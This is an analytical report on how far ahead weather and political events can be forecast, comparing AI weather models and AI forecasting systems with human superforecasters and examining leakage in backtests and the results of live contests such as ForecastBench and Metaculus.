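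These estimates assume that the model behaves like the real atmosphere, and they come from one winter period and one summer period. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. Sun (2020) answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that their concern about model errors doesn't apply to a limit defined for a perfect model. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether errors grow as fast in the model as in the real atmosphere. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that forecasts of medium-sized weather features may often fail because of errors in the large patterns. If so, measuring the large patterns better could still help a good deal.

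The limit also applies only to forecasts of the weather at a given moment. ECMWF, the European weather centre, reported that forecasts of some quantities now have skill beyond two weeks because slow patterns such as El Niño are more predictable than individual storms.

### Useful forecasts at 27 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They took 732 forecasts, two for each day of 2020, and compared each with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and reran the forecast, repeating this hundreds of times. They did this for the first 14 days of every forecast and the first 32 days of 61 of them.

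The changes reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the 61 longer tests, forecasts stayed above the usual 0.6 threshold for usefulness for 27.5 days, and were significantly better than the originals for 33 days. The changes were about as large as the typical uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere. So GraphCast would have made useful forecasts nearly four weeks ahead from starting states that meteorologists couldn't have ruled out.

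Vonich and Hakim say that nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Forecasters could have used only a small part of the correction in advance. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, the error over 30 days fell by 1% to 2%.

Some of the gain also came from making up for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The gain in Pangu-Weather suggests that some of the corrections brought the starting states closer to the truth, although Pangu-Weather could not use all the information in them.

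### The missing butterfly

The main objection to this result is that AI weather models may not have a butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with a physics-based model. They took pairs of starting states that differed by about the size of real measurement errors, then divided the differences by 1,000. In the physics-based model, the tiny differences grew very fast at first, as Lorenz's argument implies. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at the same slow rate as large ones. This would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit, which Selz and Craig regard as false. If GraphCast has the same fault, a good 27-day forecast may be possible in its simplified atmosphere but not in the real one.

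Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast does behave this way, but they point out that they scored their forecasts against the real weather. On the usual view, no starting state should lead to a good forecast of the real weather a month ahead, yet they found one in every case they tested. They suggest that errors in small features may affect the large patterns only weakly. However, they chose the starting states using the real weather, which weakens this reply. If thunderstorms too small for the model to represent had diverted the jet stream in the second week, the procedure could have adjusted the starting state to produce the same diversion in another way. Nobody could have known to make that adjustment beforehand.

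Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several more AI models and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors did grow quickly at first, but only because of numerical noise. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. The models learn the average effect of these processes on large patterns without the rapid errors that come with them. If they are right, AI forecasts are so good partly because the models don't reproduce the butterfly effect.

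Their evidence includes four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Errors in the one-hour version grew much as expected from the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, against 9.3 for the 24-hour version. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error, so this comparison alone doesn't prove their explanation. They got a similar result in a simple artificial system where they controlled which variables the models were given. Models trained on every detail forecast the large-scale variables about seven times less accurately than models trained on those variables alone.

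Forecasters may therefore not want to restore the missing physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tests four recent AI models, calls for better physical constraints, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether adding them would be worth a loss of accuracy. They also think the results are a reason to re-examine theories of predictability, so the two-week limit is less settled than it was.

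AI weather models have already caught up with physics-based ones in everyday use. In 2024, Palmer described the two as comparable in skill. By August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues reported that AI models beat the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures, using far less computing power. Major forecasting centres are adopting AI models, and *AICON* (2026) describes a global one already in operation. The clearest weakness of AI models is extreme weather without precedent in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a study in which physics-based models did better on record-breaking events.

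### From weather to politics

Weather supports the comparison that Reeves made in AGI Friday in one important respect. Forecasts can reach a limit even when the forecaster knows the equations and has enormous computers, and past a certain point much better information may add almost nothing. The arrival of AI also fits his expectations, because AI has improved on the previous best method, but so far not by an enormous margin. The AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested gave useful forecasts for about nine days, close to the ten that physics-based models had reached by 2018.

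Next month's weather is an unrepresentative example because it lies beyond the limit for day-to-day forecasts. Tomorrow's weather is chaotic too, yet forecasters predict it well. Political questions also become easier near their deadlines, and superforecaster teams in the Good Judgment Project made smaller errors as those deadlines approached. The ceiling therefore depends on how far ahead people are forecasting, and humans could be close to it for a war next year but well below it for a vote next week.

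The history of weather forecasting also supports the AI Futures Project's position. In the 1980s, the estimated theoretical limit was already about two weeks, but useful forecasts reached only one week ahead. Anyone who took the best forecasters' record as the limit would have underestimated it by half. Decades later, Zhang and colleagues still saw "ample room" for improvement, because they had an estimate of the limit that didn't depend on anyone's forecasting record.

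Meteorologists estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted by running a model twice from nearly the same state and watching the runs diverge. Political forecasters have no such estimate, because nobody has equations for a parliament or an army that could be used to simulate a coup. Even for weather, the estimates range from about two weeks to more than a month, depending on the method and on what counts as skill. An estimate for politics should be far less certain, which makes it hard to show either that humans are near the ceiling or that they aren't.

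Weather also provides far more repeated cases than politics does, although weather forecasting shows that arguments from scarce data can be wrong. Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI models did it with about 40. The researchers assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. The AI models instead learned how the weather changes over a few hours, and could apply what they learned about storms in one region to another. Forty years contain more than 58,000 six-hour steps, each covering the whole planet. An AI system might likewise learn about coups in one country from strikes and mutinies in others, but it would have far fewer examples, and journalists and officials record them much less consistently than satellites record clouds.

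Unlike storms, governments react to forecasts, which makes some political events harder to predict than the weather. But people also make the future more predictable on purpose, by fixing election dates, signing contracts and announcing policies in advance. The date of the 2028 presidential election is already certain, for example, though nobody can say whether it will rain in Washington that day.

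## Early claims of superhuman AI forecasting and how they were checked

The first claims that AI systems could forecast as well as people, or better, date from 2024. Developers have since replaced the language models involved several times, so these claims show little about how well AI forecasts today. They still matter because most of them came from backtests, which are tests on questions whose answers are already known, and some later claims rely on the same method. Critics have explained publicly why backtests make a system look better than it is.

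### A system that came close to the crowd

Language models on their own were poor forecasters at the time. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 of them on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket. Most did about as well as someone who always says 50%, or worse.

Halawi and colleagues then built software that led a model through the steps a human forecaster takes. It would split an election question into smaller ones about campaign money or the economy, search news archives for each, and have a cheaper model discard irrelevant articles and summarize the rest. GPT-4 then read up to 15 summaries, wrote arguments for and against, checked itself for overconfidence and gave a probability. The team also trained a second version of GPT-4 on examples of reasoning that had led to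 better forecasts than the crowd's on earlier questions. The final forecast averaged three answers from each version, leaving out the extremes.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Best model on its own (GPT-4) | 0.208 |
| System without news search or extra training | 0.206 |
| System without extra training | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Average of crowd and system, with the crowd counting four times as much | 0.146 |

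Most of the system's gain came from reading the news. The full system achieved about 70% of the crowd's improvement over always forecasting 50%, which Halawi and colleagues described as nearing the crowd. FutureSearch, which was selling its own AI forecaster, disagreed in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. It pointed out that Halawi and colleagues treated a Brier score difference of 0.02 as large, while their system trailed the crowd by 0.03.

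Halawi and colleagues also reported that their system beat the crowd in some settings. The clearest case was when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the question was in its early stages and the search had found at least five relevant articles. There the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Both scores are barely better than always saying 50%, and these cases made up only 22% of the forecasts. Selecting these cases also requires a crowd forecast, so the result shows how AI could help a crowd more than how it could replace one.

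### FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine and claimed that its forecasting was superhuman. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented the bot as a response to the political forecaster Nate Silver, who had said that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no special training. It searched for news, listed reasons for and against, and gave a probability.

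Phan and colleagues said that the bot beat experienced individual forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. They reasoned that the bot was superhuman because crowds mostly are. By that definition, a superhuman forecaster could still be no better than a group of people, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor later predicted.

The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which the bot's accuracy was 87.7% (± 1.4 points) and the crowd's was 87.0%. If accuracy means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the bot's lead was about one question. The bot's Brier score was 0.0999 and the crowd's was 0.0952 (lower is better). The bot beat the crowd on this measure only after a statistical correction for poor calibration, which lowered its score to 0.0934. FutureSearch suggested that a fair test would apply the same correction to the crowd.

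Halawi ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot improved on always saying 50% by only half as much as the crowd did. One reader in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong discussion of the announcement, thought this result was so bad that someone else should check it. But Halawi's test was also a backtest with the same search method, so any leaked information would probably have helped the bot there too.

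People who typed in their own questions got some strange answers. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance before 2050, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. It gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the 2025 NBA Finals, which is impossible because they all play in the same conference. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Scott Alexander suspected that the bot mistook some questions for more popular ones that resembled them. Asked whether Joe Biden would be president the following year, its answer discussed whether he was too old to stay in office, though he had already left the race. A few hand-picked questions can't measure accuracy, and Phan and colleagues had already acknowledged that the bot did poorly on recent events and was sometimes inconsistent. Still, a forecaster that makes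 such mistakes seems unlikely to match a good crowd.

### How a backtest goes wrong

A backtest is fair only if the system has no information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how later information can leak in at almost every stage.

Testing forecasters only on questions that have already resolved can give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher included the question in a 2025 test because it had resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be no. Similarly, Halawi and colleagues' questions had all resolved by January 2024, and one asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found this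 fault in at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions and at least 10% of another set. If the faulty questions were of average difficulty, answering them all perfectly would have improved Halawi and colleagues' score by only about 0.007.

The problem is worse when researchers write the questions afterwards from news stories, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, and anyone who sees it can guess the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this set without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. It answered only 55% correctly on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from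 Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

The outcome may also be in the model's training data. Developers publish a training cutoff date to warn users about stale knowledge, not to guarantee that the data contains nothing later. Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023. Halawi found that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as speaker of the US House of Representatives. He became speaker at the end of that month, and one of the Metaculus questions was about this.

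Asking a model about events after its training cutoff is a weak check for leaks. When Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a 2023 meeting between Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, it listed none. When they added to the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not prove that this was a leak, because newspapers had discussed in October the possibility of a meeting. Halawi and colleagues had asked their models about 20 major events after the cutoff and found no knowledge of any, but a model could pass that test by leaving out information it had learned in training.

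Search can also leak later information. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a chosen date, but they often get the dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting results to September 2024 or earlier, and got a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October.

Publishers also edit articles without changing the original date. One of FiveThirtyNine's test questions asked whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A LessWrong reader searched for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff date of 1 October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code looked for signs that a page had changed, but doubted that those signs were reliable.

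The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the same discussion that search results can reveal later events even when the pages are unedited, because today's search engine ranks old pages using what has happened since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid pandemic. Filtering by date can't fix this, since the pages really are old.

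Leaked search results can make a poor forecaster look excellent. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model scored 0.24 (lower is better) when it read only documents free of later information, no better than with no documents. With documents that strongly hinted at or stated the outcome, it scored 0.108. Halawi and colleagues used Google News, so some of their system's gain from search may have come from leaks.

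In November 2026, the date filters of commercial search services still let through information from after the cutoff date, according to *ForecastGym* (2026). One service, Exa, removed pages with late dates but kept pages with no date, which made up 61% of its results. Google's Gemini scored 0.080 with Exa's filtered results, far better than any model or the prediction market did on evidence collected before the outcome.

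Finally, the AI may have made its forecasts later than the humans did. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, a 2024 paper by Hsieh, Fu and Chen, compared AI forecasts with those of a crowd on Manifold. FutureSearch objected that the crowd's forecasts dated from 15 April 2024, while the model made its forecasts on an unspecified later date, with only Google's date filter to keep out newer information. Someone who forecasts on the 25th whether a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month has a large advantage over someone who forecast on the 15th. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their system with the crowd on the same dates.

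A small leak can noticeably improve a model's Brier score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the probability the model would have given without the leak to the true outcome. Each error then shrinks by that fraction, and because the Brier score squares errors, it falls to (1 − w)² of its leak-free value. For example, a model that would have given 40% to an event that happened would have scored 0.36. If a vague memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a 75% reduction.

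None of this proves that leaks produced the 2024 results. Paleka and colleagues say that the faults make high scores hard to trust, but that they have no proof that fixing the faults would lower the scores.

### Scoring forecasts made in advance

These disputes led to a rule of scoring only forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome. ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments follow it. Metaculus invited the Center for AI Safety to enter its bot in a live series under this rule and offered to pay for the computing.

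Even when a system makes its forecasts before the outcomes are known, it can copy the price from a prediction market and appear to match the human crowd without any skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest showing systems the market price and scoring how much they improve on it.

A worse forecaster can also win a contest by luck. Suppose that one hidden event, such as a presidential election, makes every question in the contest either two-thirds likely or one-third likely to resolve yes, with equal chances. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and expects a log score of −0.69 per question. One who bets on the first outcome and always says two-thirds expects −0.64 if she is right about the event and −0.87 if she is wrong. Her average score is worse, but half the time she beats the honest forecaster. If many systems compete, the top one may have won by making the right bet,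 so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to fix backtests. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models on 477 questions and found a 52% performance gap between models told to ignore what they knew and models that didn't have the knowledge.

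Another common check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized the answers. Four still did better on the older questions, probably because a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another that can't have seen the answers. They found no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models that the common check would have flagged. That makes some backtests more credible, but the method only detects answers a model has memorized, not answers that leak through its search results.

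Some later claims to match superforecasters still rely on backtests, which use questions that have already resolved. The most careful is *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its system, against 0.111 for superforecasters, on two sets of ForecastBench questions. Its developers used an automated judge to flag leaked search results, and checked 502 search records by hand. The judge had caught 16 leaks and missed nine. When the developers dropped the flagged questions, or assumed a forecast of 50% wherever there were at least five flags, the score changed by no more than 0.001. Those checks can't correct for leaks that the judge missed, and the lead over the superforecasters was only 0.003.

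Metaculus thought in 2026 that this work had done the best job of ruling out leaks, but it still didn't accept any backtest as proof that a bot equals a superforecaster. The developers also made live forecasts on 64 prediction markets in August 2025, but compared them with market prices, not with superforecasters. They acknowledged that this was too few questions to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. Leaks are less of a concern for the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 finding of parity, because ForecastBench collects its forecasts before the questions resolve.

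## Live contests between AI systems and human forecasters

Two organizations run the main live comparisons between AI systems and skilled human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots, and the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In all of them, participants submit forecasts before the outcomes are known, so the answers can't leak.

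### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which the Institute takes from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar sites. Market questions are closer to the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because many concern one-off events. A computer can answer many dataset questions well by checking how often a series has risen or fallen before.

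Each market question comes with the price it had on its original site ten days before forecasts are due. The human forecasters saw these prices too. They were 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions on 21 July 2024, and the benchmark uses their median forecast. Developers have kept entering new AI systems since then, so the systems have mostly answered different questions from the humans.

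To compare them, the Institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market itself, using the price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.12 gets −0.02. That is better than the +0.01 of a forecaster who scores 0.05 where the market scored 0.04. The Institute then converts the result to a "Brier Index", on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. For market questions the formula is

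index = 100 × (1 − √(a + C)),

where a is the adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score over all the resolved questions. In August 2026, C was 0.0769 and the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6.

The leaderboard's overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions. C depends on which questions are in the pool. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the market did worse on the newer questions. Indexes from different months therefore can't be compared.

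### The parity result of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, a British startup. Its software splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards irrelevant or outdated results, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and produces the final probability.

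The Institute tested the gap between each system and the superforecasters by resampling the questions to estimate how much the gap varied by chance. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant when that figure is below 5%.

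A high p-value means the test didn't find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. With only 57 resolved market questions on the human side, even a fairly large difference could go undetected. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warns that the statistical link to the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time". The rankings may also change as more questions resolve.

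The result on market questions attracted the most attention because Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on them. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and scores a new system after about ten days. Early rankings like these can change within weeks. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, according to Good Judgment, but three had dropped below them by mid-April.

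### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial stake, objected within days that the Institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. The difficulty adjustment partly addresses this by scoring each side relative to the market of its own time. But the adjustment doesn't show whether prediction markets have become more or less accurate since 2024. If they have become more accurate, the newer AI systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did, and if less accurate, an easier one.

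The frozen baseline is a clearer problem on dataset questions. The superforecasters saw the question templates for the first time in 2024, whereas developers in 2026 know exactly what kinds of question to expect and which databases the answers will come from, so they can tune their systems accordingly.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked in unfavourable conditions, since they had many questions and little time, worked largely alone, and hardly updated their forecasts. By the company's count, about eight of them answered each question, whereas its smallest commercial projects use at least 16, who also argue with each other and revise their forecasts. Its evidence that teams do better is strong, since the Good Judgment Project assigned people to teams at random. But the median of eight people's forecasts already cancels out some of their individual errors, so a team would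 probably improve on that median by less than it would improve on one person's forecast.

The company's complaint about easy questions concerns the market half. It points out that the Institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Records and statistics help a lot with such questions, which are not the kind governments pay superforecasters to answer. This is probably the most important objection for the prediction, which is about geopolitics.

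Some superforecasters had made similar points before any AI system caught up. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes from their explanations. One argued that an AI system will eventually beat the human score by chance because developers enter so many. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be very hard for AI because it requires excellent calibration across many odd questions. The first reported parity came less than five months after the survey appeared.

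### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices they see, which takes no forecasting skill. The Institute had found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's published data and code to work out how much this matters. By 11 August 2026, 527 entries had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of them had scored worse than the market and none had demonstrably scored better.

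The benchmark scores entries against the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the question. The post's summary, that the 442 did worse than the price they were shown, is therefore not quite accurate. On the questions where both prices are known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entry could improve slightly on the price in the question and still be among the 442. Dominus also calculated that anyone who submitted the price in the question would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher.

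The Institute's own baseline models did much better when they were given the market price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than forecasting 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1, which was still lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

These figures describe the typical entry, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on the best. Two entries stand out:

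| Entry | Market index, August 2026 | Margin over the due-date price (Brier) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 | 0 | |
| Copying the price in the question | 70.9 | −0.008 | |

Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score, since even a system that looked up the latest price would have reached only 72.3. But neither p-value would remain significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the two entries don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute singled out its own system for topping the same leaderboard, on many of the same questions. The best of several hundred entries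 has usually had some luck, so Cassi's true margin is probably smaller than 0.022.

If the margins are real, they are also evidence about the ceiling. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so a good forecaster could remove at least some of the market's error. Cassi's system reached a similar margin by a very different method. Both could be near the same limit, or both could start from the same price and add the few improvements that are easy to find.

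Good Judgment thinks that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. It cites a Financial Times test of AI forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut, but an overconfident forecast usually scores well on a single likely event, so this one meeting is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The test was also a backtest, though it had controls against leaks.

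The Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. News reports since the start of October don't appear to mention any results. Good Judgment expects little from the exercise if the superforecasters again work alone, and says it would prefer a continuing contest in which people update their forecasts on questions chosen by real decision-makers.

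### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a live contest between bots and professional forecasters, called Pros, whom it picks for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Ten Pros forecast on a sample of the bots' questions. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days per question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots could forecast only in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, which prevented them from copying the humans. The 99 shared questions included numerical ones, such as the average price of petrol in the United States in April, and yes-or-no ones, such as whether the company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May.

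Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and does the same for ten bots. It chooses the bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, because choosing them by their results on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky on those questions.

The head-to-head score for a question that resolves yes is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

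Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3) = +29, based on the probabilities of "no". A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table gives the bot team's average score per question. Metaculus didn't publish a Pro comparison for the second half of 2025.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
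|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% where the Pros said 70%. At −0.26 they would have said 69.8%. Metaculus seems to have been surprised by how little the bots improved in the first four seasons, and then by how much they improved in the next. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027, but it based that projection on leading models that all used the same simple instructions. Outside developers' bots, which have better research tools and combine several models, had nearly caught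 up by September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) announced the spring results.

The Pros' leads were statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but not in 2026. Metaculus reported p-values of 0.247 for spring 2026 and 0.935 for summer, which aren't directly comparable because the spring test was one-sided (whether the Pros were ahead) and the summer test was two-sided (whether there was a difference in either direction). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.49 for spring.

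The summer interval in the table is calculated from the p-value, because Wilson doesn't give one in his main findings. It is wide enough to include a clear lead for either side. Metaculus has estimated that leading models gain about 0.9 points a month on a similar scale, or about 4 points over a season. The summer contest was too noisy to show whether that happened. Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer (p = 0.784).

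In the spring, the two teams still disagreed a good deal on individual questions. The interval implies that scores varied from question to question by about 18 points, compared with about 42 in the second quarter of 2025. A variation of 18 points is what you might see if one team often said 60% where the other said 50%. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were behind by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and ahead by 3.5 on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to rely on. If that pattern is real, the average is weaker evidence about coups and elections, which are mostly yes-or-no questions.

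The Pros look stronger when forecasters are compared individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four of the ten did. But the Pros had read each other's forecasts and comments, so their individual scores already reflect some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots worked separately and gained more when Metaculus combined their forecasts. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

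Rankings of individuals also depend more on luck than the team comparison does, because more people and bots could end up in the wrong place. The drop from nine to four still suggests that the bots gained on the Pros. In spring, the best bot averaged 20.5 points a question and the top Pro averaged 25.3, on a measure that compares each forecaster with all the others. The intervals around those two scores overlapped.

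### The Metaculus Cup

Astral Codex Ten reported that humans took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup and Preseen's AI came third. In the Summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or European Union country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much Brent crude oil would cost.

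Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to Hindustan Times, he beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hobbyists also built seven of the top ten bots in the spring FutureEval tournament. The bots draw on the same few companies' language models, which would make their scores similar whether or not they were near any limit, so these results don't necessarily show that a low ceiling keeps extra effort from improving accuracy.

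De Neufville, who works with Preseen, described the Cup results in Telling the Future as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the rankings a good deal. If the top forecasters were a group of equal skill, well ahead of everyone else and half of them AI systems, AI systems would take at least three of the top five places half the time. The Summer Cup is good evidence that several AI systems belong in the top group, but weak evidence that they are better than the humans in it. The Fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so its results were not available by December.

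### Why the contests can disagree

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39 superforecasters, mostly alone, in July 2024 | Ten professionals, live, able to confer | Anyone who enters |
| AI side | Each entry separately | Ten best bots combined | Each entry separately |
| Forecast that counts | One forecast per market question | The one standing when the question closes | All of them, for as long as the question is open |
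| Questions | Yes-or-no only, half from datasets | Yes-or-no, numerical, multiple choice | About fifty topical questions |
| Latest result | Best AI systems level with humans | AI behind by 0.26 points | AI first, second and fifth |

The Cup rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, so it favours a bot that can check the news every hour over a person with other work to do. FutureEval removes most of that advantage by counting only the forecast standing when a question closes and giving people three days to work on it. Bots that were only as good as Pros at judging a given set of facts could still win the Cup by noticing new facts sooner. Noticing news sooner is a real forecasting advantage, but people could close the gap by setting up alerts.

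A Cup winner only has to beat other individuals, while a FutureEval bot team faces ten skilled people who have talked to each other. FutureEval therefore answers most of Good Judgment's objections, since its humans forecast live, work together and can't be copied, although these Pros are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that the Pros were winning "by a large margin", but the spring results, published six weeks later, showed that the margin had almost disappeared.

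Human forecasters may also be getting help from AI. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If some of the Pros did so in 2026, part of their score is due to AI, and the contest understates how far AI has overtaken people working without it.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

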